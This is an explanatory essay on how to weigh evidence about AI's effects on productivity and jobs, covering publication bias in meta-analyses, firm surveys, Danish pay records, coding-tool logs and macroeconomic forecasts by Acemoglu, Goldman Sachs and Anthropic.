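*Assessing the impact of AI on the labor market* pooled 371 estimates of AI's effects on employment, wages, income, vacancies, productivity and the demand for skills, from 19 studies published between 2019 and 2024. It found no evidence of publication bias using either a linear funnel test, which includes PET, or non-linear tests. The average effect of AI was not significantly different from zero.

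That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a funnel test on 19 studies could easily miss bias. Take an invented example with plausible numbers. Suppose AI has no average effect, but true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the studies' standard errors vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose also that half of the published estimates appeared only because they were significant and positive. The tilt would be half of 2.34, or 1.17, with a standard error of about 0.05 ÷ (0.02 × √19), or 0.57. The test would detect it only about half the time.

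Funnel tests also miss selection that works in both directions. A study showing that AI destroys jobs is as newsworthy as one showing that it creates them, and journals may prefer either to a study that finds no effect. The funnel would then have a gap in the middle but stay symmetrical. The average might still be about right, but large effects would look more common than they are. A selection model with separate thresholds for gains and losses could detect this.

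A rise in productivity and a fall in employment can also cancel each other out in a pooled average. The study put all the estimates on one scale by using partial correlations, which, like Fisher's Z, do not show how many jobs or how much pay is at stake. A *t* statistic of 2, for example, gives a correlation of about 0.2 with 100 observations and 0.02 with 10,000. For that reason, *Conventional wisdom, meta-analysis, and research revision in economics* (Gechert, Mey and colleagues, 2024) excludes meta-analyses that report only partial correlations from its comparison.

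Studies of technology and jobs can suffer from publication bias. Carbonara and Santarelli, in *The Labor Market Impact of Generative AI*, describe a meta-analysis of 30 papers on industrial robots, which found that those reporting larger job losses were more likely to be published. Correcting for this made the average loss slightly smaller, but it remained significant.

### Why education looks so much worse

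The corrections change the estimate far more in research on AI and learning. Bartoš and colleagues (*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, PsyArXiv preprint, 2026) combined 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses and averaged over several models of publication bias. The corrected effect was 0.196 standard deviations (interval 0.000 to 0.323), about a third of the uncorrected one. The interval starts at exactly zero because some of the models assume no effect and keep part of the weight in the average. A new study could find an effect anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations.

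A well-known meta-analysis of 51 studies by Wang and Fan (2025) reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance, with an effect size of 0.867. Within a week, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, a reanalysis also led by Bartoš, found that the evidence for a benefit disappeared after correction. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reported numerous mistakes in the data extraction. The journal retracted the meta-analysis in April 2026. The corrections in this section all start from the published numbers, so they can't fix errors in those numbers.

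The problems go well beyond that paper. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports an audit by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor who found serious flaws in all 14 meta-analyses he examined. In one underlying study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no sessions. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits.

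At least one recent estimate is higher. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis updated every two months, pooled 37 studies of generative AI in mathematics teaching. In November 2026 it reported an effect of 0.52 and no evidence of publication bias. The effect may be larger because AI helps more with mathematics than with other subjects, but bias tests also have less power with 37 studies, so they could have missed some bias.

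If the same two-thirds reduction applied at work, Coupé and Wu's simple average of 26% would fall to about 9%, but there are good reasons not to apply the reduction directly.

- *The outcome is different.* Schools want pupils to know more after the tool is gone, while an employer can usually leave the tool switched on. In the programming courses that Maier and colleagues pooled, the effect on exam results was 0.76 when students could use AI in the exam and −0.06 when they could not.
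- *The comparisons are often worse.* NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* cites an analysis of two meta-analyses in which most of the underlying studies had no properly comparable control group. Most of the studies that Coupé and Wu pooled decided by lot who got the tool.
- *The tools are different.* Bartoš and colleagues included AI of every kind, much of it older than ChatGPT, although they found no substantial difference between studies from before and after 2023.

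Education research shows that agreement between meta-analyses is poor protection against bias. All 39 meta-analyses that Barshay describes found a benefit, but they largely share the bias of the studies they include.

### How much economics results usually shrink

Gechert and colleagues offer a benchmark from outside AI. They compared 24 influential meta-analyses in economics with the accepted view on each question. In 17 of them, the corrected effect was substantially closer to zero than the accepted view, or had the opposite sign. The typical reduction was 45% to 60%, whether they measured the accepted view by a leading study, GPT-4's answer or the simple average of the published estimates. For the effect of minimum wages on employment, for example, the simple average was −0.19 and the corrected figure was 0.04. But the estimated return to a year of schooling stayed at 7%.

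The same reduction would lower Coupé and Wu's simple average from 26.2% to between 10% and 14%. That is within the range of 7% to 17%, so the AI literature would need only a typical level of bias to fit it.

The benchmark probably overstates the typical reduction across economics. About a third of its 24 meta-analyses came from a survey that asked specialists which meta-analyses had done most to overturn conventional wisdom, so those that confirmed the accepted view were less likely to be mentioned. Many of the underlying studies were also not experiments, and researchers have more ways to search for a significant result in such studies than in a randomised trial. Both points suggest that the correction for AI should be smaller than 45% to 60%, which would put the gain towards the top of the range.

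### What a disagreement between methods means

Buliskeria, Elminejad and colleagues reanalysed research on lost schooling during the pandemic using a funnel-based method (PET-PEESE), a selection model and model averaging (RoBMA). One method of each kind is a sensible minimum, because two funnel-based methods can give similar results when both are wrong in the same way.

| Method | What it needs | What a disagreement suggests |
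|---|---|---|
| PET and PEESE | Studies of varied precision, with gains unrelated to their standard errors | If they fall far below a selection model, something other than hidden null results may tilt the funnel, such as baselines or easier tasks in small trials |
| Trim-and-fill | A funnel that would be symmetrical if complete | If it adds no studies but Egger's test finds a tilt, its zero settles nothing |
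| p-curve | Independent significant results with similar true gains | If it is well above the others, gains probably vary and the significant results come from favourable settings |
| Selection model | A fair number of insignificant results, and few nudged across the threshold | If it finds strong selection but the funnel is symmetrical, researchers may be leaving out null results between large gains and large losses |
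| Worst-case average | Enough insignificant results to average | If it stays clearly above zero, a preference for significant results is unlikely to explain the whole gain |
| RoBMA | At least one roughly correct model among those it averages | If its interval is much wider than the others, the data fit several explanations and a single corrected figure is too confident |

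## Compare the studies with firm surveys and official records

Corrections for publication bias all start from published results. Surveys and administrative records offer a separate check, because they cover everyone, or a sample of everyone, and the people who collect them report whatever they find. A central bank that asks thousands of firms about AI publishes its findings even if they show no effect, and a tax authority records pay without knowing who uses a chatbot. If published trials overstate AI's effect at work, these sources should show a smaller one.

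These sources have errors of their own. Some people don't answer surveys, and they may differ from those who do. Executives have to guess what their sales would have been without AI, and workers have to remember how long a task used to take. Records also arrive late. A study of Danish pay that came out in March 2026 uses data that end in December 2024.

Measures of AI use are often weak too. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while 41% of workers in a population survey used generative AI for work that November. In the same month, 78% of the American firms surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* used some kind of AI. The three surveys asked different people different questions, so all of these figures may be right. But a researcher who compares users with non-users has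 to know which is which, because mislabelling shrinks the result:

measured effect = true effect × (share of real users in the "user" group − share of real users in the "non-user" group)

Suppose AI raises output by 6%. If 90% of the firms labelled as users really use it, but so do 40% of those labelled as non-users, comparing the two groups gives an estimated gain of only 3%.

### What nearly 6,000 executives reported

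Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. They used existing panels run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Staff recruit the American and British members by telephone, confirm their position and pay them nothing, since paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. Over ten years, sales and employment growth in those two panels has followed the national figures. This suggests the firms are typical, but it doesn't show that their executives can isolate the effect of AI.

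| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on employment in the past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | Over 90% |
| No effect on productivity in the past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Productivity gain expected over the next three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The 89% includes firms that do not use AI. Assuming only firms that use AI could notice an effect, about 16% of them did (11 of every 69). The paper's earlier abstract gave the share without an effect as "over 80%", so articles about the study may quote either figure.

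Executives chose from five answers, which Yotzov and colleagues turned into numbers: 7.5% for a gain of more than 5%, 2.5% for a smaller gain, zero for no effect, and the matching negative values for losses. The average gain was 0.29% over three years. This method could easily miss small gains, because an executive whose firm gained 0.5% would probably report no effect. If every firm that reported no effect had gained 0.5%, the average would be about 0.7%.

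The expected 1.4% gain comes from a minority of firms, since 60% of executives expected no effect over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues weighted the countries by their number of responses, so Germany, with about 2,500, counts for more than the United States. Weighting by the size of each economy would raise the figure. The executives also expected AI to cut employment by 0.7%, while American employees who answered the same question expected a rise of 0.5%. The executives' past forecasts of their firms' sales and employment have been accurate, but they have no such record of forecasting AI's effects.

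American executives in another survey were more optimistic about the gains so far. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives reported that AI had raised productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. METR found the same kind of gap among programmers, so the 0.29% figure could be too high as well as too low.

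### Pay and hours in Denmark

Danish researchers can link a worker's survey answers to official records of that person's pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) for 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. They invited 115,000 people to take the survey in late 2024 and received about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. Because the response rate was about 22%, they checked the respondents against the registers for age, earnings and wealth. They also randomly varied the incentive for taking part, and found that people's willingness to answer made little difference to the results.

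Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the pay of chatbot users and similar non-users changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any pay gap that already existed. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024 and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large gains.

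The first version of Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) ruled out effects larger than 1% and reported that users saved 3% of their time on average. The revision changed the 1% limit, has a new title, and puts more emphasis on how work is changing.

The result is strong evidence against large early effects on pay, but much weaker evidence about productivity. If users became 3% more productive and employers passed half of that on, pay would rise by 1.5%, which the study could not rule out. Its comparison of workplaces is a weaker test still. About 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 76% where the employer only encouraged their use. By the formula for mislabelled users, if the effect of encouragement were at most 2%, the effect of use itself could still be almost 6% (2 ÷ 0.35).

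Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check whether firms that adopted chatbots produced more. Their method also cannot detect changes that affect users and non-users equally, such as gains that competition between employers might spread to everyone in an occupation.

### What workers do with the time they save

Surveys of workers measure time more directly than pay records do. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) ran a nationally representative survey in August 2024 for *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* and found that 28% of American workers used generative AI at work. The share had hardly changed when they repeated the survey in November, and they used a new question to estimate the potential gain for the whole economy. That estimate has to include people who do not use AI, which is why the later survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation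 of Time* put the saving across the whole workforce at only 1.4% of working time.

These time savings raise output only if people use the time productively. In Denmark, 85% of users said they used the saved time for other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. People may be reluctant to admit to longer breaks, but these answers suggest that they spent most of the saved time working.

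Some of the saved time went on work that the chatbots had created. About 8% of users took on new tasks where the employer did nothing to promote the tools, and about 17% did where the employer promoted them. Of these new tasks, 35% involved checking AI output or compliance with rules, and 26% involved fitting the tools into the workplace. Many teachers said they now had to detect homework written by AI. If teachers mark essays faster but use the time to investigate who wrote them, the school's output does not rise, although that time would count as saved in a survey.

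### From lines of code to released software

Software logs record each stage of programming work, so researchers can look more closely at where gains disappear. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed. The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

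| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents, which finish a task alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | Not measured |

Most of the gain disappears in the early stages. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with a fixed amount of human effort, such as reviewing. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, output at the next grows by

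[θ × *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output and ρ depends on how easily extra code can replace human effort. Their best fit for autocomplete gives θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, which means that the two replace each other poorly.

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so *A* is 3.28. The formula predicts 54% more files changed, and the measured increase was 51%. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by more than that because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

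This simple model fits two numbers to five results, and developers can shift their effort to wherever work piles up. The estimated effect on releases also varies by tool. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code made 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the tools or the people who chose them caused the difference.

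Developers may also adopt a tool just as they become busier. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a software-packaging tool that does not use AI. Commits rose by about 23% in the long run, so busier developers could explain some of the AI effect, but far from all of it.

Users have not taken up the extra software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are poor or people have no time to find them.

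### How quickly an estimate ages

Demirer and colleagues also show that one tool's effect can change within months. They followed developers who adopted Claude Code in the first three weeks after its release in February 2025. The effect on commits fell, levelled off, and then rose sharply after Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Developers who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model did not change, showed no such rise, so better models are a more likely cause of the rise than practice.

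Much of the evidence on AI at work comes from before these changes.

| Evidence | Period it covers | Newest coding tools at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot trials in three companies | 2022 to 2023 | Autocomplete |
| Most studies in the pooled average of 7% to 17% | 2023 to 2024 | Autocomplete and chatbots |
| Danish pay records | Up to December 2024 | Autocomplete and chatbots |
| Executives' reports of past effects | About 2023 to the end of 2025 | Interactive agents from early 2025, autonomous ones from May |
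| Demirer and colleagues | 2022 to March 2026 | All three generations |

Interactive and autonomous agents have since raised AI's effect on programmers' commits about fivefold and its effect on releases about threefold. A sound estimate from 2023 could therefore be three to five times too low for the tools of early 2026, depending on whether it measured releases or commits. Nobody has published a comparable series for other office work, where tools may have improved less.

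Publication bias and the age of the studies push a published average in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. Surveys and official records can also be out of date. Humlum and Vestergaard's null result comes from workers with the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so it is no more current than the trials it might correct.

### Official productivity statistics

National statistics cover every firm, but they also reflect everything else that affects output. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, reports that US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half the rate of the 1995 to 2004 boom. Growth has since risen to about 2.2%. In the web version of the essay, also published by the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson points out that AI could be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration.

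Economists disagree about whether AI is raising productivity in the official data. In February 2026, Ma's *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* reported the view that faster growth in 2025 marked AI's "harvest phase". In March, Alex Imas changed his mind after a large upward revision to the data, writing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity* that they showed signs of AI gains. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effect was small so far and that the acceleration probably began before generative AI spread.

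Output per hour can also rise because firms buy more equipment. Total factor productivity removes that effect by measuring output against labour and capital together. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and machines, rose by 0.07%. That counts against a broad gain from AI so far, but it does not rule out a later one. Fortune (2026) notes that output per hour also grew faster than total factor productivity in the mid-1990s, during the computer boom.

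Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market gains that came with it. Both effects come from spending and do not show that anyone works more productively. Furman does see signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

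*AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026) quotes Furman's July estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour grew by roughly 14% over that period, at his average of 2.1% a year. Half a point lies between the executives' 0.29% and the 1.4% of hours that workers say they save. But it comes to less than 0.1 points a year, too small to separate from other influences on national statistics. Those statistics can be evidence against a very large effect, but they cannot distinguish a small one from none.

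### How much of the gap each explanation covers

The 26.2% simple average that Coupé and Wu calculated from published studies is about 90 times the executives' figure. Most of that difference comes from light use. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used generative AI for about 1.8 hours a week. The table shows how much each published average would add to the output of a 40-hour week if the gain applied only to those 1.8 hours.

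| Gain while using AI | Extra output per worker |
|---|---|
| 26.2%, the uncorrected average | 1.2% |
| 16.7%, after the PEESE correction | 0.75% |
| 7.4%, after the PET correction | 0.33% |

Light use means that AI affects few tasks, which reduces the 26.2% gain to 1.2%, a factor of 22. Researchers could test this explanation further by linking hours of use from software logs to each firm's output. If the explanation is right, firms where staff use AI for ten hours a week should show much larger gains than firms where they use it for one.

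Correcting the average for publication bias lowers the expected gain from 1.2% to between 0.33% and 0.75%. The lower figure, from PET, is close to the 0.29% average that executives reported, but this is weak support for PET. If the firms that reported no effect had each gained half a percent, the executives' average would be about 0.7%, so the survey fits both corrections. To choose between them, researchers would need trials from companies that agreed in advance to release every result.

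If unused time savings explained the rest of the gap, workers would finish tasks faster but their teams would produce no more with the same staff. The Danish answers suggest that people do not simply take the time off, though they may spend it on work that adds little to sales. A company could test this explanation by timing the tasks and counting what the whole team produces over several months.

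Companies may have to redesign work before a new technology pays off. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) gave the example of factories built around one large engine that drove the machines by belts. Electricity brought large gains only when owners were willing to redesign the factories. Economists call the resulting pattern a *productivity J-curve*. Measured productivity falls at first, because firms spend time on training and redesign that the statistics do not count as output, and rises later.

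Suppose the insurer's 100 clerks each write 20 letters a day. In the first year, five of them stop writing letters to set up the assistant, and the other 95 write 3% more. The daily total falls from 2,000 letters to 1,957, so output per clerk falls by about 2%. In the second year, all 100 clerks write letters again, each producing 10% more than at the start, and the total rises to 2,200. A study that ended after the first year would show only the 2% drop.

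Furman told Feng that some firms are in the first stage and that most have not yet used AI on a large scale, while perhaps 10% have worked out how to gain from it. The share of new Danish tasks that involve setting up the tools also fits a J-curve. But people can use a J-curve to explain away any disappointing result unless they say beforehand when the rise should come. Following the same firms for several years would test the explanation. If it is right, the firms that spent most on training and redesign should fall furthest behind at first and then overtake the others.

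Older tools cannot explain why trials from 2023 showed larger gains than firms did in 2025, because the firms had better tools. They may explain why the firms' gains were small in absolute terms, since executives were averaging over three years that mostly predated coding agents. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If better tools matter, reported gains should rise even among firms where staff use AI for the same number of hours as before.

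A single dataset could test several of these explanations if it recorded hours of AI use, time per task and output for the same firms over several years. The test would be much stronger if the firms introduced the tools at randomly chosen dates. Denmark already has some of this data. Adding company accounts from after 2022 to Humlum and Vestergaard's records would show whether the workplaces that encouraged chatbots sold more per worker, even though they did not pay more.

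## Put the corrected figure into a labour forecast

Much of the gap between trial results and firms' results comes from how little of the working week involves AI. Economists forecast AI's effect by multiplying the gain per task in published studies by the share of work they expect AI to reach. Publication bias affects the estimated gain but not the estimated share, so its importance depends on how uncertain the share is.

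### Acemoglu's four inputs

The best-known calculation comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the economy-wide gain from making a task cheaper depends on how much of the economy the task accounts for and how much its cost falls. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as a product of four numbers:

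gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those where using AI pays × labour's share of costs × saving per task

In the April 2024 version of the paper, Acemoglu used these inputs for a ten-year forecast.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do, weighted by wages | 19.9% | Ratings of occupational tasks by a team led by OpenAI researchers |
| Share of those tasks where AI would pay within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
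| Labour's share of costs | 0.57 | Industry data |
| Saving in labour cost per task | 27% | The average of two studies |

The first two inputs multiply to 4.6%, the share of tasks affected. The forecast is then 0.046 × 0.57 × 0.27, or 0.71%.

The 0.57 converts a saving in labour costs into a saving in total costs. Coupé and Wu mistakenly describe it as the share of jobs exposed to generative AI. Taken literally, their description would mean that AI cuts costs across the economy by 15.4% (0.27 × 0.57), about 22 times Acemoglu's result.

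The total also depends on the version. The April 2024 draft gives 0.71%, or less than 0.55% after allowing for smaller gains on tasks that are hard for AI to learn. A revision the next month lowered these totals to 0.66% and 0.53%. With the other inputs unchanged, 0.66% implies a labour share of about 0.53. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) notes that 0.71% is the gain over the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year.

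The 27% averages a trial in which people finished writing tasks in 40% less time and a study in which customer service agents resolved 14% more problems per hour. Converting the second result to the same scale gives a 12% time saving and an average of 26%, so mixing the scales makes little difference here. The bigger problem is that there are only two studies. If results vary with a standard deviation of about 19 points, as they seem to in Coupé and Wu's sample, the average of two randomly chosen studies has a standard error of about 13 points. These two were not chosen at random, since they were among the most widely discussed early findings.

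### When the share of tasks matters more than the bias

The next table replaces the 27% with the corrected averages of 16.7% and 7.4%, then varies the share of tasks affected. Each figure is the gain in total factor productivity over ten years.

| Share of tasks affected | Saving of 27% | Saving of 16.7% | Saving of 7.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 0.71% | 0.44% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 1.54% | 0.95% | 0.42% |
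| 19.9% (AI pays on every task it can do) | 3.06% | 1.89% | 0.84% |
| 25% | 3.85% | 2.38% | 1.05% |

Replacing 27% with 16.7% divides the forecast by 1.6, and replacing it with 7.4% divides it by 3.6. Raising the share of tasks from 4.6% to 19.9% multiplies the forecast by 4.3, which outweighs either correction. If AI were cost-effective on 37% of the tasks it can do, instead of 23%, that would be enough to cancel the milder correction.

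The 23% could easily be too low, because it comes from computer vision. A factory that wants cameras to inspect parts usually has to pay for a custom system, while an office can buy a chatbot subscription. Reported use also suggests that the figure is too low. American employees reported spending 1.8 hours a week on generative AI, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Hours of use are a different measure from wage-weighted tasks, but use in late 2025 was already close to the share that Acemoglu expected after ten years.

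The lower rows of the table probably overstate the gain because they apply the same saving to every task. Companies and researchers both tend to start with the tasks that suit AI best. If AI saves 16.7% on the first 4.6% of tasks but only 5% on the other 15.3%, the gain is 0.87%, less than half the 1.89% in the table.

The corrected averages also differ slightly from the formula's input, which is the saving in labour cost per unit. A 16.7% rise in output per hour cuts that cost by 14.3%, which lowers the forecast from 0.44% to 0.38%. Coupé and Wu's average includes gains in quality as well as output, and better quality does not reduce the insurer's cost of writing a letter.

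### Goldman Sachs and the older AI studies

In March 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs published a much larger forecast. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023) estimated that widespread use of generative AI could raise annual American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years.

They classified 13 of 39 kinds of work activity as open to automation, but only up to a difficulty of 4 on a seven-point scale, and concluded that AI could do a quarter of current work. For workers whose jobs AI would only partly affect, they assumed a productivity gain in line with five studies of firms that had adopted AI. Those studies date from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT, and found that adoption added between 1.7 and 6.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker.

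The five results average 3.1 points, but only 2.2 without the largest. Five studies are far too few for a funnel test. They also compare firms that chose AI with firms that did not, and adopters tend to have been more productive already. Hatzius and colleagues warned that the older technology was a weak guide to generative AI, but in March 2023 there was very little direct evidence to use instead.

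The forecast's nine scenarios give boosts of 0.3 to 2.9 points a year. They vary the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, the number of workers it replaces and the speed of adoption, but all use the same gain from the five studies. In the scenario where AI replaces nobody, the boost is 1.2 points, all of it from people becoming more productive in their jobs. If the published gains were twice the true ones, a typical exaggeration in economics, that boost would fall to about 0.6 points.

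Goldman Sachs' own growth forecast is also much lower than the 1.5 points that people usually quote. According to the bank's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, AI would add 0.4 points to American GDP growth by 2034. Adding the full 1.5 points would count some gains twice, because the bank's forecasts already assume that technology will improve, and underlying productivity growth has been slowing.

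### A forecast from Claude's conversations

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses the company's own data instead of trials. Anthropic took 100,000 conversations with Claude, the AI model it sells, and asked Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken a professional working alone and how long the user spent on it with Claude. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and its estimates imply a time saving of 80%.

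Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of working time and of national wages and assumed no gain on tasks missing from the sample. If everyone adopted the current models over ten years, American labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year.

This figure and Acemoglu's result need to be on the same scale to be compared. Anthropic assumes that investment in equipment keeps pace, so labour productivity rises by the gain in total factor productivity divided by labour's share. On that assumption, Acemoglu's 0.71% gain in total factor productivity becomes a 1.24% gain in labour productivity over ten years, or 0.12 points a year, about a fifteenth of Anthropic's figure.

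Most of that difference comes from the gain per task. Anthropic measures this gain as the logarithm of the speedup, so an 80% time saving, which means working five times as fast, gives 1.61. A total gain of 18% over ten years would require AI to speed up about 11% of all work by that much (0.18 ÷ 1.61). That is 2.4 times Acemoglu's share of tasks, while the gain per task is six times Acemoglu's. If the corrected trial averages replaced the 80% saving, the same 11% of work would add 0.17 percentage points a year with PEESE and 0.08 with PET.

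The 80% saving has never been checked against timed work. Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But that comparison tests how well Claude judges the length of a task from a short description. Nobody timed the people in the conversations, and the transcripts do not show how long they spent fixing the answers. Anthropic acknowledges this, and notes that trials have generally found smaller savings and that one found a loss of time.

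Task selection may matter even more. People choose which tasks to bring to Claude, and Anthropic's method applies the saving on those tasks to every task of the same kind. Suppose the insurer's clerks use the assistant only for awkward letters, which are one in ten, and save 80% of the time on each. The method would give an 80% saving on all their letters. If awkward letters take up a fifth of their letter-writing time, the true saving is at most 16%.

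### Anthropic's lower estimates

In January 2026, Anthropic's fourth Economic Index report revised the estimate using a million conversations and a million records from businesses that build Claude into their own software. The result was again 1.8 points a year before any adjustments, but this doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times and chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points.

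Anthropic then made two adjustments. The first multiplied each time saving by Claude's success rate on that task, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points for conversations and 1.0 for business records.

The second adjustment allowed for bottlenecks. Anthropic combined the tasks in each occupation with the formula

speed of the whole job = [sum of (time share × task speed^ρ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

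where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Take a clerk who spends half the day on letters, which now go five times as fast, and half on phone calls, which AI does not change. When σ is close to 1, as in the original estimate, the job goes 2.24 times as fast. When σ is 0.5, it goes 1.67 times as fast, which is also what happens if the clerk simply does the same letters and calls as before and finishes in 60% of the time.

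If tasks are hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5), the estimate after the discount for failed tasks falls to 0.8 points for conversations and 0.6 for business records. If tasks substitute easily (σ = 1.5), the estimate before the discount rises to 2.2–2.6 points.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing adjustments that cut its own headline figure by more than half. But the adjustments correct only for failures inside the recorded conversations, not for people who stopped using Claude or work that users never brought to it. Outsiders can download summary data but cannot read the conversations.

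### Why a productivity figure is not a jobs figure

To turn any of these results into a number of jobs, a forecaster has to assume how much more people will buy:

change in jobs ≈ change in output − change in output per worker

Suppose AI raises output per worker in an industry by 10%, wages make up 57% of costs, and firms pass the whole saving on to customers. Prices fall by about 5.7%. If each 1% cut in price raises sales by 0.5%, output grows by 2.9% and jobs fall by about 7%. If each 1% cut raises sales by 2%, the same trial evidence implies that output grows by 11.4% and jobs rise by about 1%.

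Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) reports that in the United States, lower costs raise demand and employment where AI helps workers, which partly offsets the losses where AI replaces them. The net effect over the previous year was about 16,000 fewer new jobs a month and a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the unemployment rate.

Coupé and Wu warn that a 17% productivity gain does not mean 17% less demand for labour, because AI speeds up only some of a worker's tasks and some of the measured gains are in quality. If the insurer's clerks spend half their time on letters, a 16.7% productivity gain on letters reduces their total working time by about 7%.

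Counting the tasks that AI is used for can understate or overstate its share of a job. Anthropic found that Claude is used for only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them is entering data, which takes up most of their time. It is used for half of microbiologists' tasks, but not for the laboratory work that takes them the longest.

The forecast also depends on whether AI takes over the harder or the easier tasks. Anthropic's report applies a framework by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson to three occupations. Technical writers and travel agents lose some of their more skilled tasks to AI, so more people could do the remaining work, and the framework would predict lower wages but more jobs. Real estate managers lose routine record-keeping, so the framework would predict higher wages but fewer jobs.

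Finally, new kinds of work appear. Hatzius and colleagues cite research by Autor and others finding that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, and evidence that, since the 1980s, technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles for them. No trial of an AI assistant can measure either effect.

### The labour forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Goldman Sachs has produced several similar estimates of job losses using different methods. In 2023, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace people in any job where it could do at least half of the work. They estimated that these jobs made up 7% of American employment. This figure does not depend on a productivity gain.

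By January 2026, Goldman Sachs was basing its forecast of job losses on productivity. Fortune (2026) reports that the bank's economists expected a 15% rise in labour productivity to displace 6–7% of jobs over the adoption period and to raise unemployment by about 0.6 points at its peak. According to the Miami Herald, a later figure of 15 million jobs rests on a historical rule that each 1% gain in productivity from technology has tended to raise job destruction by about half a percentage point over the following two years. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, the economist Joseph Briggs estimates that 9% of workers will be displaced over ten years, but expects new jobs to absorb them.

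The size of the productivity gain therefore determines the number of jobs lost. Applying the half-point rule to Acemoglu's calculation gives a loss of 0.6% of jobs if the saving is 27%, 0.4% if it is 16.7% and 0.2% if it is 7.4%. In a workforce of about 165 million, that is between 300,000 and 1 million jobs over ten years, compared with Goldman Sachs' figure of 15 million.

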